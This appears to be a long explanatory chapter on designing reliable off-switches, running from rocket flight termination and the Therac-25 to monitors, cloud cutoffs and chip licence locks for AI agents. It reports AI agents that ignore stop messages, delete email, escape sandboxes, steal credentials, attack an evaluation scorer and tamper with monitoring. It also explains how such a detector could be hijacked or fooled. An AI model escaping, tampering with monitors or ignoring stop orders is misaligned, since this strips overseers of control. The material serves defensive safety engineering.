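Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket took off from New Zealand in May 2017. Flight safety officers could end the flight if the rocket left its course, and they relied on position data from a contractor's ground equipment. Four minutes after launch, at an altitude of 224 kilometres, that equipment lost contact with the rocket, and the officers ended the flight as their procedures required.

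The rocket was on course. According to Rocket Lab's findings, published by SpaceNews, the contractor had not switched on forward error correction, which repairs data damaged during transmission. The company's own receivers did not have this problem, and when engineers replayed the recorded radio signal through correctly configured equipment, the data came out clean. In *White Sands Flight Safety Officials Play Role in Space Milestone*, Roberts (2018) describes the event from the perspective of the team that ended the flight, and also says that the rocket was on a safe path.

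The officers were right to stop the flight given what they could see, because a rocket that nobody can track might come down anywhere. The mistake was to make their tracking depend on one setting on one device when good data was reaching the same launch site. A second feed could have prevented the false stop, but it could also have caused the officers to miss a real danger if they had trusted it when it was wrong.

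### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. This is close to a heartbeat, since the car waits until it gets an answer.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. In a later filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says that the spike came at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended service at 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were at dark lights, and after more than 96 per cent of them the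 car drove on by itself.

The weak point was the number of people available to answer requests. Suppose remote workers serve 800 cars and can handle 20 requests a minute. If each car asks once an hour, about 13 requests come in each minute, and the workers keep up. If each car asks after every half hour of driving, requests come in faster than the workers can answer them, and the queue grows until each car waits about ten minutes, even if every car and link is working perfectly.

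A car waiting at an intersection also isn't in a safe state if an ambulance is behind it. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the call time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The agency warns that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that its staff were too busy to record everything.

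Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This reduces the false stops by letting the cars' software make more decisions on its own, which is reasonable only if those decisions are good. The cars also need a better place to wait, such as the side of the road.

Needless stops do more harm when many systems stop at once. In Wuhan, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the road one evening in 2026. Reuters (2026) reported that the police blamed a "system failure" whose cause was still under investigation, so a lost network link may or may not have been responsible.

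### What software adds

The gateway is a computer, and its program can fail in ways that a relay can't. The program can hang. An update can break a stop that worked the day before, so earlier test results may no longer apply. If the program shares a library (a package of ready-made code) with the system it is supposed to stop, one bug can disable both.

The program can also get into a state that nobody has tested. A program with 20 on/off settings has about a million combinations, which a machine could test in 12 days at one per second. With 30 settings, testing would take 34 years. Differences in the order and timing of events add still more cases.

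Timing mattered in the Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine of the 1980s. For X-rays, it fired an intense electron beam at a metal target, and for electron treatment it used a far weaker beam without the target. Firing the intense beam without the target would give the patient an enormous overdose. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that physically prevented the beam from firing if the parts were in the wrong position, but the Therac-25's designers left most of that job to the software. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died.

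In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and part of the program missed any correction made in that time, so a slow typist would never have found the bug. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54". The operator was used to frequent harmless faults and pressed the key to proceed, which gave the patient a second dose. The operator couldn't hear or see the patient because the intercom to the treatment room was broken that day and the camera was unplugged.

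The next year, a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass caused an accident in Yakima, Washington. The program skipped a position check whenever the counter was at zero.

The older Therac-20 had the same bug as the machine in Tyler, but its hardware stopped the beam, so the bug only blew fuses. The software had seemed safe partly because the hardware kept its errors from causing harm, and the designers then removed much of that hardware from the newer machine. After the accidents, the manufacturer added a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam independently of the software.

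Software can be a useful additional trigger, but a designer who wants to replace a hardware stop with software should first find out how often the hardware stop has activated.

### Watchdog timers

A *watchdog timer* monitors a heartbeat inside a single machine. A program has to reset this separate timer every second or so, and if the program hangs, the timer runs out and cuts the power or restarts the computer.

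A watchdog can help a lot with hangs. The small computer that read the conveyor's button and thermostat had a PFD of 0.005. Suppose hangs account for 0.004 of that and a watchdog catches nine out of ten of them. The computer's PFD then falls to 0.0014, and the PFD of the whole path, with one contactor, falls from 0.0085 to 0.0049. That is still worse than the 0.0035 for a button wired directly to the relay.

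The watchdog detects only a missing reset. If a small background routine resets the timer, it may keep doing so after the code that reads the button has hung. Designers therefore require each important task to confirm that it is running before the program can reset the timer. Some watchdogs also treat a reset that comes too early as a fault, which catches a program stuck in a fast loop. The timer needs its own clock, because a failure of a shared clock could stop both it and the computer. A watchdog that restarts the computer must leave the belt stopped until a person resets it.

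A program can also report in on time while doing the wrong thing. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) retells an account of four AI agents that ran for eleven days and passed every health check. Two of the agents were sending each other thousands of messages a day, and nobody noticed until the bill reached $47,000. A spending limit would have caught this, because it measures what the agents do rather than whether they are running.

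Hemingway's own test code shows how easily a stop can be given the wrong default. Before each step, his agent checks a flag outside its control and halts if the flag is set to stop, but it continues if the flag is missing. The flag is therefore a stop message, and losing the record would silently disable it. Requiring the agent to find a valid permission before it continues would turn the flag into a heartbeat. With either design, the agent checks only between steps, so a step that hangs would prevent the next check. The code also limits the agent to 50 steps, and this limit still applies if the flag fails.

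### Stopping an agent by chat message

In February 2026, Summer Yue connected her email to an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model tools, memory and chat channels. PC Gamer (2026) describes Yue as director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence. She told the agent to suggest what to delete and do nothing until she said so. In her account, quoted by Willison (2026), this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction when it did.

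The agent began deleting emails. Its user wrote "Do not do that" from her phone at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent continued, and she had to run to the computer hosting it.

Her messages probably arrived, but the program didn't treat them as orders to stop. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the code, shows that until then the program had recognised only the command "/stop" and six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The word had to be the whole message, so "STOP OPENCLAW" didn't work. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026), published within days of the incident, list both that phrase and "do not do that" as new stop phrases. They don't mention Yue, but the match with her wording suggests that her case prompted the change.

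A longer list helps, but people in a panic will still use words that aren't on it. Looser matching would cause false stops, for example when somebody writes "don't stop yet". A separate stop button avoids the problem. OpenClaw's web page already had one, but Yue was using a chat app.

Some stops also still depended on the agent or on what the program was doing. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* tells users to ask the agent to end a background process. In June 2026, the Openclaw Newsletter (2026) listed a proposed fix for "/stop", which did nothing while a user's command to compress a long conversation was running.

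### Who may send the order

A remote stop also needs a way to tell who is sending the order. The agent that shut itself down for an impostor was also running on OpenClaw. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make such agents misbehave. When an impostor copied the owner's display name, the agent wasn't fooled in the channel where the conversation had started, but it was in a new one. It was judging identity from what it could see in the chat, including a display name that anyone can change.

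The usual way to keep strangers from stopping the system is *authentication*, in which a conventional program checks a secret key to confirm who sent the command. It also locks out an employee whose key has expired. If staff are locked out in one emergency out of 200, authentication adds 0.005 to the PFD, more than three times as much as the link and the gateway together.

These effects are reversed for a heartbeat:

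| What goes wrong | Stop message | Heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails, or somebody jams it | The stop is blocked | The system stops needlessly |
| Staff lose the key | The stop is blocked | The system stops needlessly |
| A stranger forges the signal | The system stops needlessly | The system runs on in an emergency |

A heartbeat therefore needs strict authentication, and losing the key stops the system rather than leaving it running. Each pulse should also carry a number that never repeats, or an attacker could record old pulses and replay them to keep the system running. The same idea appears in proposals for AI chips that work only while someone keeps renewing their licence.

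How strictly a stop message should be checked depends on how much harm a false stop does. The shop could give ten employees keys that can stop the agent but can't restart it or change anything else. If a key were stolen, the shop would lose some sales, and one expired key wouldn't matter much. Restarting can require a stricter check, because delaying a restart is rarely dangerous. The conveyor can keep a local button that needs no key, since the warehouse door keeps most strangers away from it.

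## Detecting a dangerous AI without exposing the switch to it

Authentication keeps strangers from sending a stop command, but it doesn't help when the trigger is a program that must read what the AI writes. Suppose the online shop wants to stop its agent automatically when it behaves dangerously, even if no employee notices. The shop installs a detector that reads the agent's messages, code and orders and can revoke the agent's keys. Because the agent produces everything the detector reads, a flaw in the detector might let the agent write an input that takes control of the detector and the switch it operates.

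### Why detection may expose the switch

The worry rests on four premises:

1. A switch that reacts to signs of a dangerous AI must read data that the AI can shape.
2. Finding those signs in rich data, such as text, code or network traffic, takes complex software.
3. Complex software can have flaws, which somebody who controls its input can exploit.
4. Whoever controls the detector also controls the switch.

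If all four conditions hold, adding a detector may give the AI a way to disable its own off-switch. Of the four, a designer can most easily break the link between controlling the detector and controlling the switch, though this link is easy to leave unstated.

The argument applies to detectors that have to recognise something subtle, such as a plan to deceive the shop's staff. It mostly does not apply to simple triggers, such as the conveyor's thermostat, which measures one temperature, or the shop's order counter, which tracks one number that the agent can change only by ordering more or less.

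### The exchange under Critch's post

A version of this argument appeared in the comments under Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), a post about how many institutions acting together might make the world safer from AI. Critch gave the example of an "AI immune system", in which the internet would become far more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters would shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI agents. Critch left the details open.

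Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, asked whether "way more secure" meant secure even against attacks on hardware flaws. A second commenter replied that such attacks need many conditions to hold at once, and that engineers can already build systems that are practically impossible to hack. These systems run fixed code from read-only memory, can't run outside programs, accept very little input, and have redundant hardware.

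A third commenter then asked whether a system that detects rogue AI could ever be as secure as a perfect tic-tac-toe program, which could be safe from everything except physical tampering. Stopping rogue AIs would take far more monitoring than people could do, so computers would have to do it. Nobody yet knows how to do the job, so the software would probably be big and complex, and therefore hackable.

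The second commenter argued that a security analysis should consider what the attacker can control, not just the system's task or complexity. A computer that accepts only authenticated messages in a fixed format gives an outsider very little control. The immune system is harder to protect because it has to read traffic from anyone, so its designer must assume that the AI can send it anything.

The commenter then sketched a design that accepts this. A cluster of computers reads the traffic, and an attacker may take over some of them. Each computer can raise an alert only by filling in a fixed set of fields on a small separate device, which encrypts the result. A central supervisor receives the alerts over a local network with no outside connection, and a person reviews them before anything happens. An attacker who controls one of the computers can put false information in the fields but can't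 send any other kind of message. Each computer also sends a heartbeat so the supervisor can detect a crash.

A false alert might still deceive the reviewer, and a captured computer might keep up its heartbeat while reporting nothing. The commenter pointed out that the second failure has the same effect as a detector failing to recognise the AI, which can happen without any hacking.

The questioner agreed that complexity doesn't by itself make a system hackable, but still worried about updates. Each new version can bring new bugs, and a rogue AI could attack the developers who write it. Without updates, the developers would have to solve a very hard problem correctly on the first try. An imprecise detector would either shut down nearly everything or miss the AI.

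The worry about updates seems to apply to the detector but not to the switch. If the two are separate, the shop can update the detector every week and leave the switch unchanged for years. A bad update could then make the detector miss a dangerous AI, but it couldn't disable the switch. The shop could also run the old version of the detector beside the new one and let either request a stop, though this would cause more false stops.

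Both commenters doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite behaviour. The second asked how the system would tell a rogue AI from human hackers or a foreign intelligence service. A designer can often avoid this question. Hugging Face blocked the intrusion of July 2026 without knowing that AI agents from OpenAI were responsible, and the intrusion was worth blocking whoever was behind it. The shop can define its triggers by what the agent does, such as opening payroll files. But such a trigger acts only once the harmful act has begun, which may be too late if nobody can undo it.

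### Attacks on safety systems

People have already attacked the equipment that stops dangerous machinery. In 2017, intruders put malicious software known as Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such controllers shut equipment down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Triton could have kept them from doing so. Instead it caused a fault, and the controllers shut the plant down in June and again in August. Investigators found the software after the second shutdown. In 2022, US prosecutors unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian state research institute over the attack.

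The fail-safe design worked well here because it turned the intruders' mistake into a spurious stop. More careful intruders might have caused no fault, and the plant would then have kept running with a safety system that only appeared to work. Staff could also have discovered the intrusion two months earlier than they did, after the June shutdown, but they missed that warning, much as the operators of the Salem reactor missed the warning from its first failure. An unexplained stop is therefore worth investigating even when the system restarts normally.

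Triton's makers were people, but AI agents have also attacked software that evaluates them. Perez cites an investigation of the July 2026 incident in which METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test. A scorer reads and judges what an agent produces, so it is in much the same position as a detector.

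*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also describes OpenAI's reports that its agents tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents openly described these attempts in their written reasoning, and METR found no evidence that they had managed to falsify that reasoning. These cases don't show how often agents behave this way, but a designer shouldn't assume that an agent won't tamper with its detector.

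### Designs that keep the switch out of reach

The designs in this table answer the argument in different ways, and a designer can combine them.

| Design | What it denies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detector and final element on separate machines | That whoever controls the detector controls the switch | Any messages that still pass between the machines |
| One-way link | That a connection to the switch lets data in | Harmful data that travels in the permitted direction |
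| One-bit "stop" output | That whoever controls the detector controls the switch | False stops, and silence when there is danger |
| Small verified parser | That reading the data takes complex software with exploitable flaws | Dangers that the permitted format doesn't show |
| Detector whose silence stops the system | That an AI gains by crashing the detector, though this isn't one of the four premises | A captured detector that keeps sending its signal |
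| Manual path that reads nothing | That the switch must read data the AI can shape | A person who notices nothing, or whom the AI misleads |

Separate machines help only if access to one doesn't give access to the other. The shop might run its detector on one computer and the service that revokes keys on another. If the same administrator password works on both, an agent that gets the password from the detector's computer can also reach the switch.

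An optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other carries data in one direction. Such a link suits the switch's status reports, because it lets staff check from their desks that the switch is working, while an ordinary network connection would also let messages in. The receiving end has no way to request a lost report again, so each report should carry a number that reveals any gaps.

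A detector with a *one-bit output* can signal the switch only to stop or not to stop. On the conveyor, the detector would control one more contact in the button's circuit, as the thermostat does, so even a compromised detector couldn't disable the button.

A one-bit alert is also easy to test, because the switch has only two possible inputs. A 64-bit alert has about 18 billion billion possible values, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years. The commenter under Critch's post therefore suggested sorting the possible alerts into classes that the supervisor should treat alike and testing examples from each. This works only if the alerts are sorted correctly.

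The drawback of a one-bit signal is that it can't identify the dangerous agent. If the shop runs twelve agents, it needs either twelve separate outputs or a stop that halts all of them. The detector can record the basis for its output in a log, as long as the switch never reads that log.

A *parser* is the part of a program that checks the format of incoming data and splits it into fields. If every order must consist of a supplier number, a product number, a quantity and a price, each of fixed length, the parser can be short enough for its developers to prove mathematically that it handles every possible input as specified. It rejects any input that doesn't fit the format, and a simple rule then compares the quantities and prices in the remaining orders with a limit. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in the specification, and it doesn't help with an order that has the right format and a reasonable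 price but is part of a fraud.

If a system is designed to stop when it loses a detector's signal, the detector should send pulses rather than a steady signal, because a computer that hangs may leave its output on. The drawback, as with any heartbeat, is false stops. If the detector goes offline for ten minutes every week for an update, the agent will stop 52 times a year unless a second detector takes over.

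The manual path runs from a button, or a call to the hosting company, to the final element without passing through any program that reads the agent's output, so no input can corrupt it. But the person deciding whether to use it still relies on screens and reports, some of which the agent may have written. The financial agents that faked profit reports, for instance, could have misled a manager who had a reliable button. A manual path works best when people also have some information that the agent can't change, such as the balance in the shop's bank account.

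The commenter's design also has a person review each alert before anything happens. That makes sense for an emitter that might destroy somebody's equipment. At the shop, the reviewer could veto a stop, and the agent could place 40 more orders during a ten-minute review. The shop would do better to stop the agent first and have a person review the alert before restarting it.

### A detector taken over and a detector fooled

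Isolating a detector limits the damage if an AI takes it over and can make its computer do things the designers never intended. The AI could still fool the detector, causing it to reach the wrong conclusion while running as designed, and isolation doesn't make that any harder.

The distinction is less clear when the detector is a language model, as is now common. Such a model may follow instructions in the text it reads, so an agent might steer it without exploiting a software bug. This is a good reason to give the model no tools and no access beyond a one-bit output.

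A hypothetical example shows how much isolation can matter. A detector recognises 80 per cent of dangerous situations unless the AI has taken it over. An employee independently notices half of all dangerous situations and presses a button. In one design, the detector and button share a computer, so a takeover disables both. In the other, each has its own contact in the circuit. The table shows the share of dangerous situations in which each design stops the AI, ignoring ordinary equipment faults.

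| Chance that the AI takes over the detector | Button only | Detector and button share a computer | Separate contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 50% | 85.5% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 70% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

If the detector and the button share a computer, the detector does more harm than good once the chance of a takeover exceeds about 44 per cent. Separate contacts prevent this, leaving false stops as the only way the detector can make things worse than the button alone.

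If the chance of a takeover is 5 per cent and the contacts are separate, preventing every takeover would raise the share from 88 to 90 per cent, while halving the detector's ordinary misses would raise it to about 93 per cent. Once the switch is isolated, the shop probably gains more by making the detector harder to fool than by making it harder to hack.

### How reliable the monitors are

A detector for an AI agent, often called a *monitor*, can read the agent's actions, written reasoning or internal activity. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), many monitoring techniques are new, and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

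Many models work through a problem in written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and might not remain possible.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models have little control over their written reasoning, which should make it hard for them to hide anything there. By November, however, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that better-trained base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some later training can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers expect models to become harder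 to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up, although they call their two measures imperfect.

AISI's own tests support the same conclusion. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to describe how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without intervention. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

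One test used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can work out without writing its steps. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning would miss that work. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though this was still hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

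Another test asked models to escape from simulated *sandboxes*, environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by a code name, did so in 32 per cent.

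The monitor must therefore have missed at least 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's successful escapes. That would be a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.45 or higher, while even the lowest safety integrity level requires 0.1 or lower. However, the conditions were unfavourable, as AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The figure also leaves out the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting those, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of runs.

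Test results may also be a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in use, because a monitor that works well on agents unaware of it may work less well on agents that expect one. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching.

Monitors that inspect a model's internal activity don't depend on what the model writes. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that Anthropic's team considers these monitors more urgent now that it expects reading outputs and written reasoning to become less effective. Anthropic already runs some in production, based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider the monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *How AI systems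 are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

A monitor with these weaknesses can still be worth adding as a trigger, as long as it doesn't replace another one. AISI found monitoring most useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. In the sandbox test, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Stronger restrictions on what an agent can reach may therefore help by blocking the easy routes and forcing the agent into behaviour that a monitor is more likely to notice.

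## Placing off-switches in agents, data centres and chips

A monitor's alarm is useful only if it reaches something that can stop the agent. In an AI system, this final element can be anything from the program that carries out the agent's actions to the chips that run the model.

Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues call these places "intervention levels" in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They point out that whoever controls the switch at a given level may be neither the AI's developer nor its owner. Every level allows narrow and broad cuts. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader cuts are likely to disrupt more people unconnected to the incident.

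### Six places to cut

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, counted from the moment the owner decides to act.

| Place | Who controls it | Speed | What else stops | What the cut depends on | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's process | The company using the agent | Seconds | Very little | Knowing where the process is | Copies and scheduled jobs |
| Credentials and tools | The company, or the services that issued the keys | Seconds, or until the keys expire | Other programs that share the keys | Services that check for cancelled keys | The process, and anything it can do without the keys |
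| Model service | The model's developer or host | Seconds to minutes | Other programs on the same subscription | The agent having no other model to use | Scheduled jobs and other ordinary programs |
| Network | The data centre, cloud provider or internet provider | Seconds to minutes | Other traffic on the same route | The agent having no second route | Everything inside the blocked area |
| Power | The data centre's operator | Minutes | Every system on the same supply | Disconnecting the backup supplies too | Copies in other buildings |
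| Chip | Whoever issues the chip's licences | Hours to days | Every program on the chip | Chips that have a lock built in | Copies on other chips |

Cutting off access to the model works well when an agent uses a hosted model, because the agent's program can't choose its next step without the model. But if the agent runs on downloaded weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), there is no outside service to cut off.

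Unlike the conveyor, a data centre keeps running when its mains supply is cut, because it has batteries and generators for that purpose. To shut it down by cutting the power, somebody has to disconnect those as well.

Cutting an agent's network access can interfere with other off-switches. If the command to end the agent's process travels over the same network, staff should send it before they cut access. They may also stop receiving the agent's status reports, which would leave them unable to check that it has stopped.

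What to cut off depends on the incident. Ji and colleagues give the example of a person misusing a commercial model, whom the company could stop by blocking an address or an account. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader cutoffs and more coordination between whoever controls them.

### One agent, three accounts and a copy

Suppose the online shop's agent runs at a cloud provider, where it has keys to three accounts, one each for orders, prices and files. It has scheduled a price change for midnight, which the provider's scheduler will carry out with its own key. The agent has also set up a copy of itself at a second provider and given the copy the three keys. Both agents use the same hosted model through the shop's subscription.

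| Cut | Original agent | Copy | Midnight job |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the original's process | Stops | Keeps ordering | Runs |
| Revoke the three keys | Runs, but can't use the accounts | Runs, but can't use the accounts | Runs |
| End the model subscription | Stalls | Stalls | Runs |
| Block the first provider's internet link | Stalls, because it can't reach the model | Runs, but can't reach the accounts | Runs |
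| Suspend the three accounts and everything in them | Stops | Runs, but can't use the accounts | Stops |
| Cut the power or lock the chips under the original | Stops, unless the provider restarts it elsewhere | Keeps ordering if the accounts are in another building | Runs if the scheduler is in another building |

No single off-switch stops all three parts. Suspending the accounts comes closest, but the copy would keep running and could use any other login it had found. Suspension would also take down the shop's checkout if that runs in the same accounts.

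A more selective plan is to revoke the three keys, cancel the midnight job and ask the second provider to shut down the copy. Every step must work, because each deals with something the others miss. If each step independently fails one time in 20, the plan fails about one time in seven.

Ending the model subscription as well adds a second way to stop both agents. If that also fails one time in 20, the chance that something keeps running falls to about one in 18. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the midnight job, so a second way to cancel it would now help more than another way to stop the agents.

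According to Ji and colleagues, anyone ordering a shutdown must find out where the incident comes from, which cut would end it with the least disruption, who controls that cut and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. The shop can prepare some of this in advance by listing every account with its owner's emergency number. It can't list copies it doesn't know about, which is a good reason to revoke the keys first.

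### How Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved similar parts on a much larger scale. The agents were taking a hacking test inside OpenAI's research environment, which had no direct internet access. They escaped through an internal server that supplied software packages. They then took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents also used leaked credentials to access four accounts at four outside services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the other two.

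Hugging Face didn't control any of this, so it cut off the agents' access to its own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It could take these steps without knowing which model was behind the attack.

In its first public account, OpenAI agrees that Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, but the attack was already shrinking. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, reports that many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including all 11 that the investigators had ranked as the most important coordinators. The investigators think some outside process probably killed them, but don't know which. On 13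 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents and contacted Modal, where they were based, to have them removed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that from 13 to 19 July agents attacked OpenAI's own internal network, where they eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A lockout took away the agents' access but left their processes running. One agent got an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded, and decided to wait for it to recover.

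OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. Three days later it made contact again about stolen Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating an alert on its own network. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI then learned, a week after the lockout, that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials because of the attack.

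Stopping the intrusion also helped Hugging Face investigate it. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's account of recovering some of the agents' logs from their base at Modal and using them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. The commercial AI models it first tried for the analysis refused to process the attack data, which nobody had planned for. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these as Anthropic's models. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers.

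### How OpenAI stopped them at the source

OpenAI controlled the agents' processes, their network and the model itself, but it took ten days to shut everything down. It had also missed earlier chances to do so. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network on 27 June. Staff traced it to the hacking test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the package server, staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began a rebuild. They resumed the tests on 7 July, and within a day the agents were back on the internet by another route.

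The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, and took full control of the machine hosting the package server.

Over the next day, staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, blocked the test from starting again and cut outbound network access. By 23 July they had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, and had locked away the weights. On 29 July they shut down another saved version of the model, which they had missed. Staff therefore need a way to check a shutdown that doesn't rely on the list of running systems they used to carry it out.

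OpenAI is building a tool that can halt tests across the company by type of agent or task. It expects responders to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a severe alert. The company is also working on a dead man's switch that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. This switch will probably cause some false stops, but pausing an internal test usually does little harm.

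OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the same incident.

### Chips that need a permit

All these cuts require somebody who knows where the AI is running and is willing to act. But the location of stolen chips may be unknown, and a data centre's owner may want to keep a dangerous model running. Some researchers therefore propose building the off-switch into the chip.

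O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a licensing system with a meter, a digital licence and a means of slowing or stopping the chip. It could work like this:

1. The meter counts how much the chip has been used, for example in hours or in clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work.
2. Before the chip's allowance runs out, its operator asks the licence provider for more.
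3. The provider issues a licence for a set amount of work on that particular chip and signs it with a secret key.
4. The chip uses a matching public key to check the signature. It also checks that the licence is meant for it and hasn't been used before.
5. If the licence is valid, the chip adds to its allowance. If the allowance reaches zero, the chip shuts down or slows down.

The licence works like a heartbeat with a long timeout. To stop the chip, the provider simply doesn't issue the next one.

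*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, because disabling a single checking circuit would unlock the whole chip. Each block generates a random number and adds to its usage allowance only when it receives a signed licence for that number, so an old licence can't be reused. Each block also does a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops doing it when its allowance reaches zero.

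The chip's results are wrong if any part of it malfunctions, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Cutting and rewiring a circuit on a modern chip is difficult because the chip's features are too small for most common editing tools to resolve. Repeating this thousands of times per chip, on thousands of chips, would be far harder. The blocks contain no secret to steal, because they only need the public key. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

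Thousands of identical blocks would still share any design flaw, much as Salem's two breakers shared a weakness. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none.

### What the chip lock costs

A switch this hard to disable also has many ways to stop a chip needlessly. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance per year of wrongly refusing to work, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1 per cent chance of failing this way each year. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips would lose about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could prevent legitimate use, but thinks manufacturers can manage this as they do for a chip's other components.

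Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. If a licence covers a week of continuous work and operators renew it daily, the licence service could be down for six days before any chip stopped. But a chip could also run for up to a week after the authorities decided to stop it, so the lock would be too slow to stop an agent that is already doing damage.

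The allowance also returns to zero whenever a chip loses power. After a blackout, every chip in a data centre would need a new licence before it could resume work, and the licence service would have to handle all the requests at once.

If somebody destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Anyone who stole a copy could issue unlimited licences. Keeping more backups reduces the risk of losing every copy but gives thieves more copies to target. Petrie also proposes requiring several parties to cooperate in signing. For example, if any three of five parties could sign together, a thief would need three keys, and the system would still work if two were lost.

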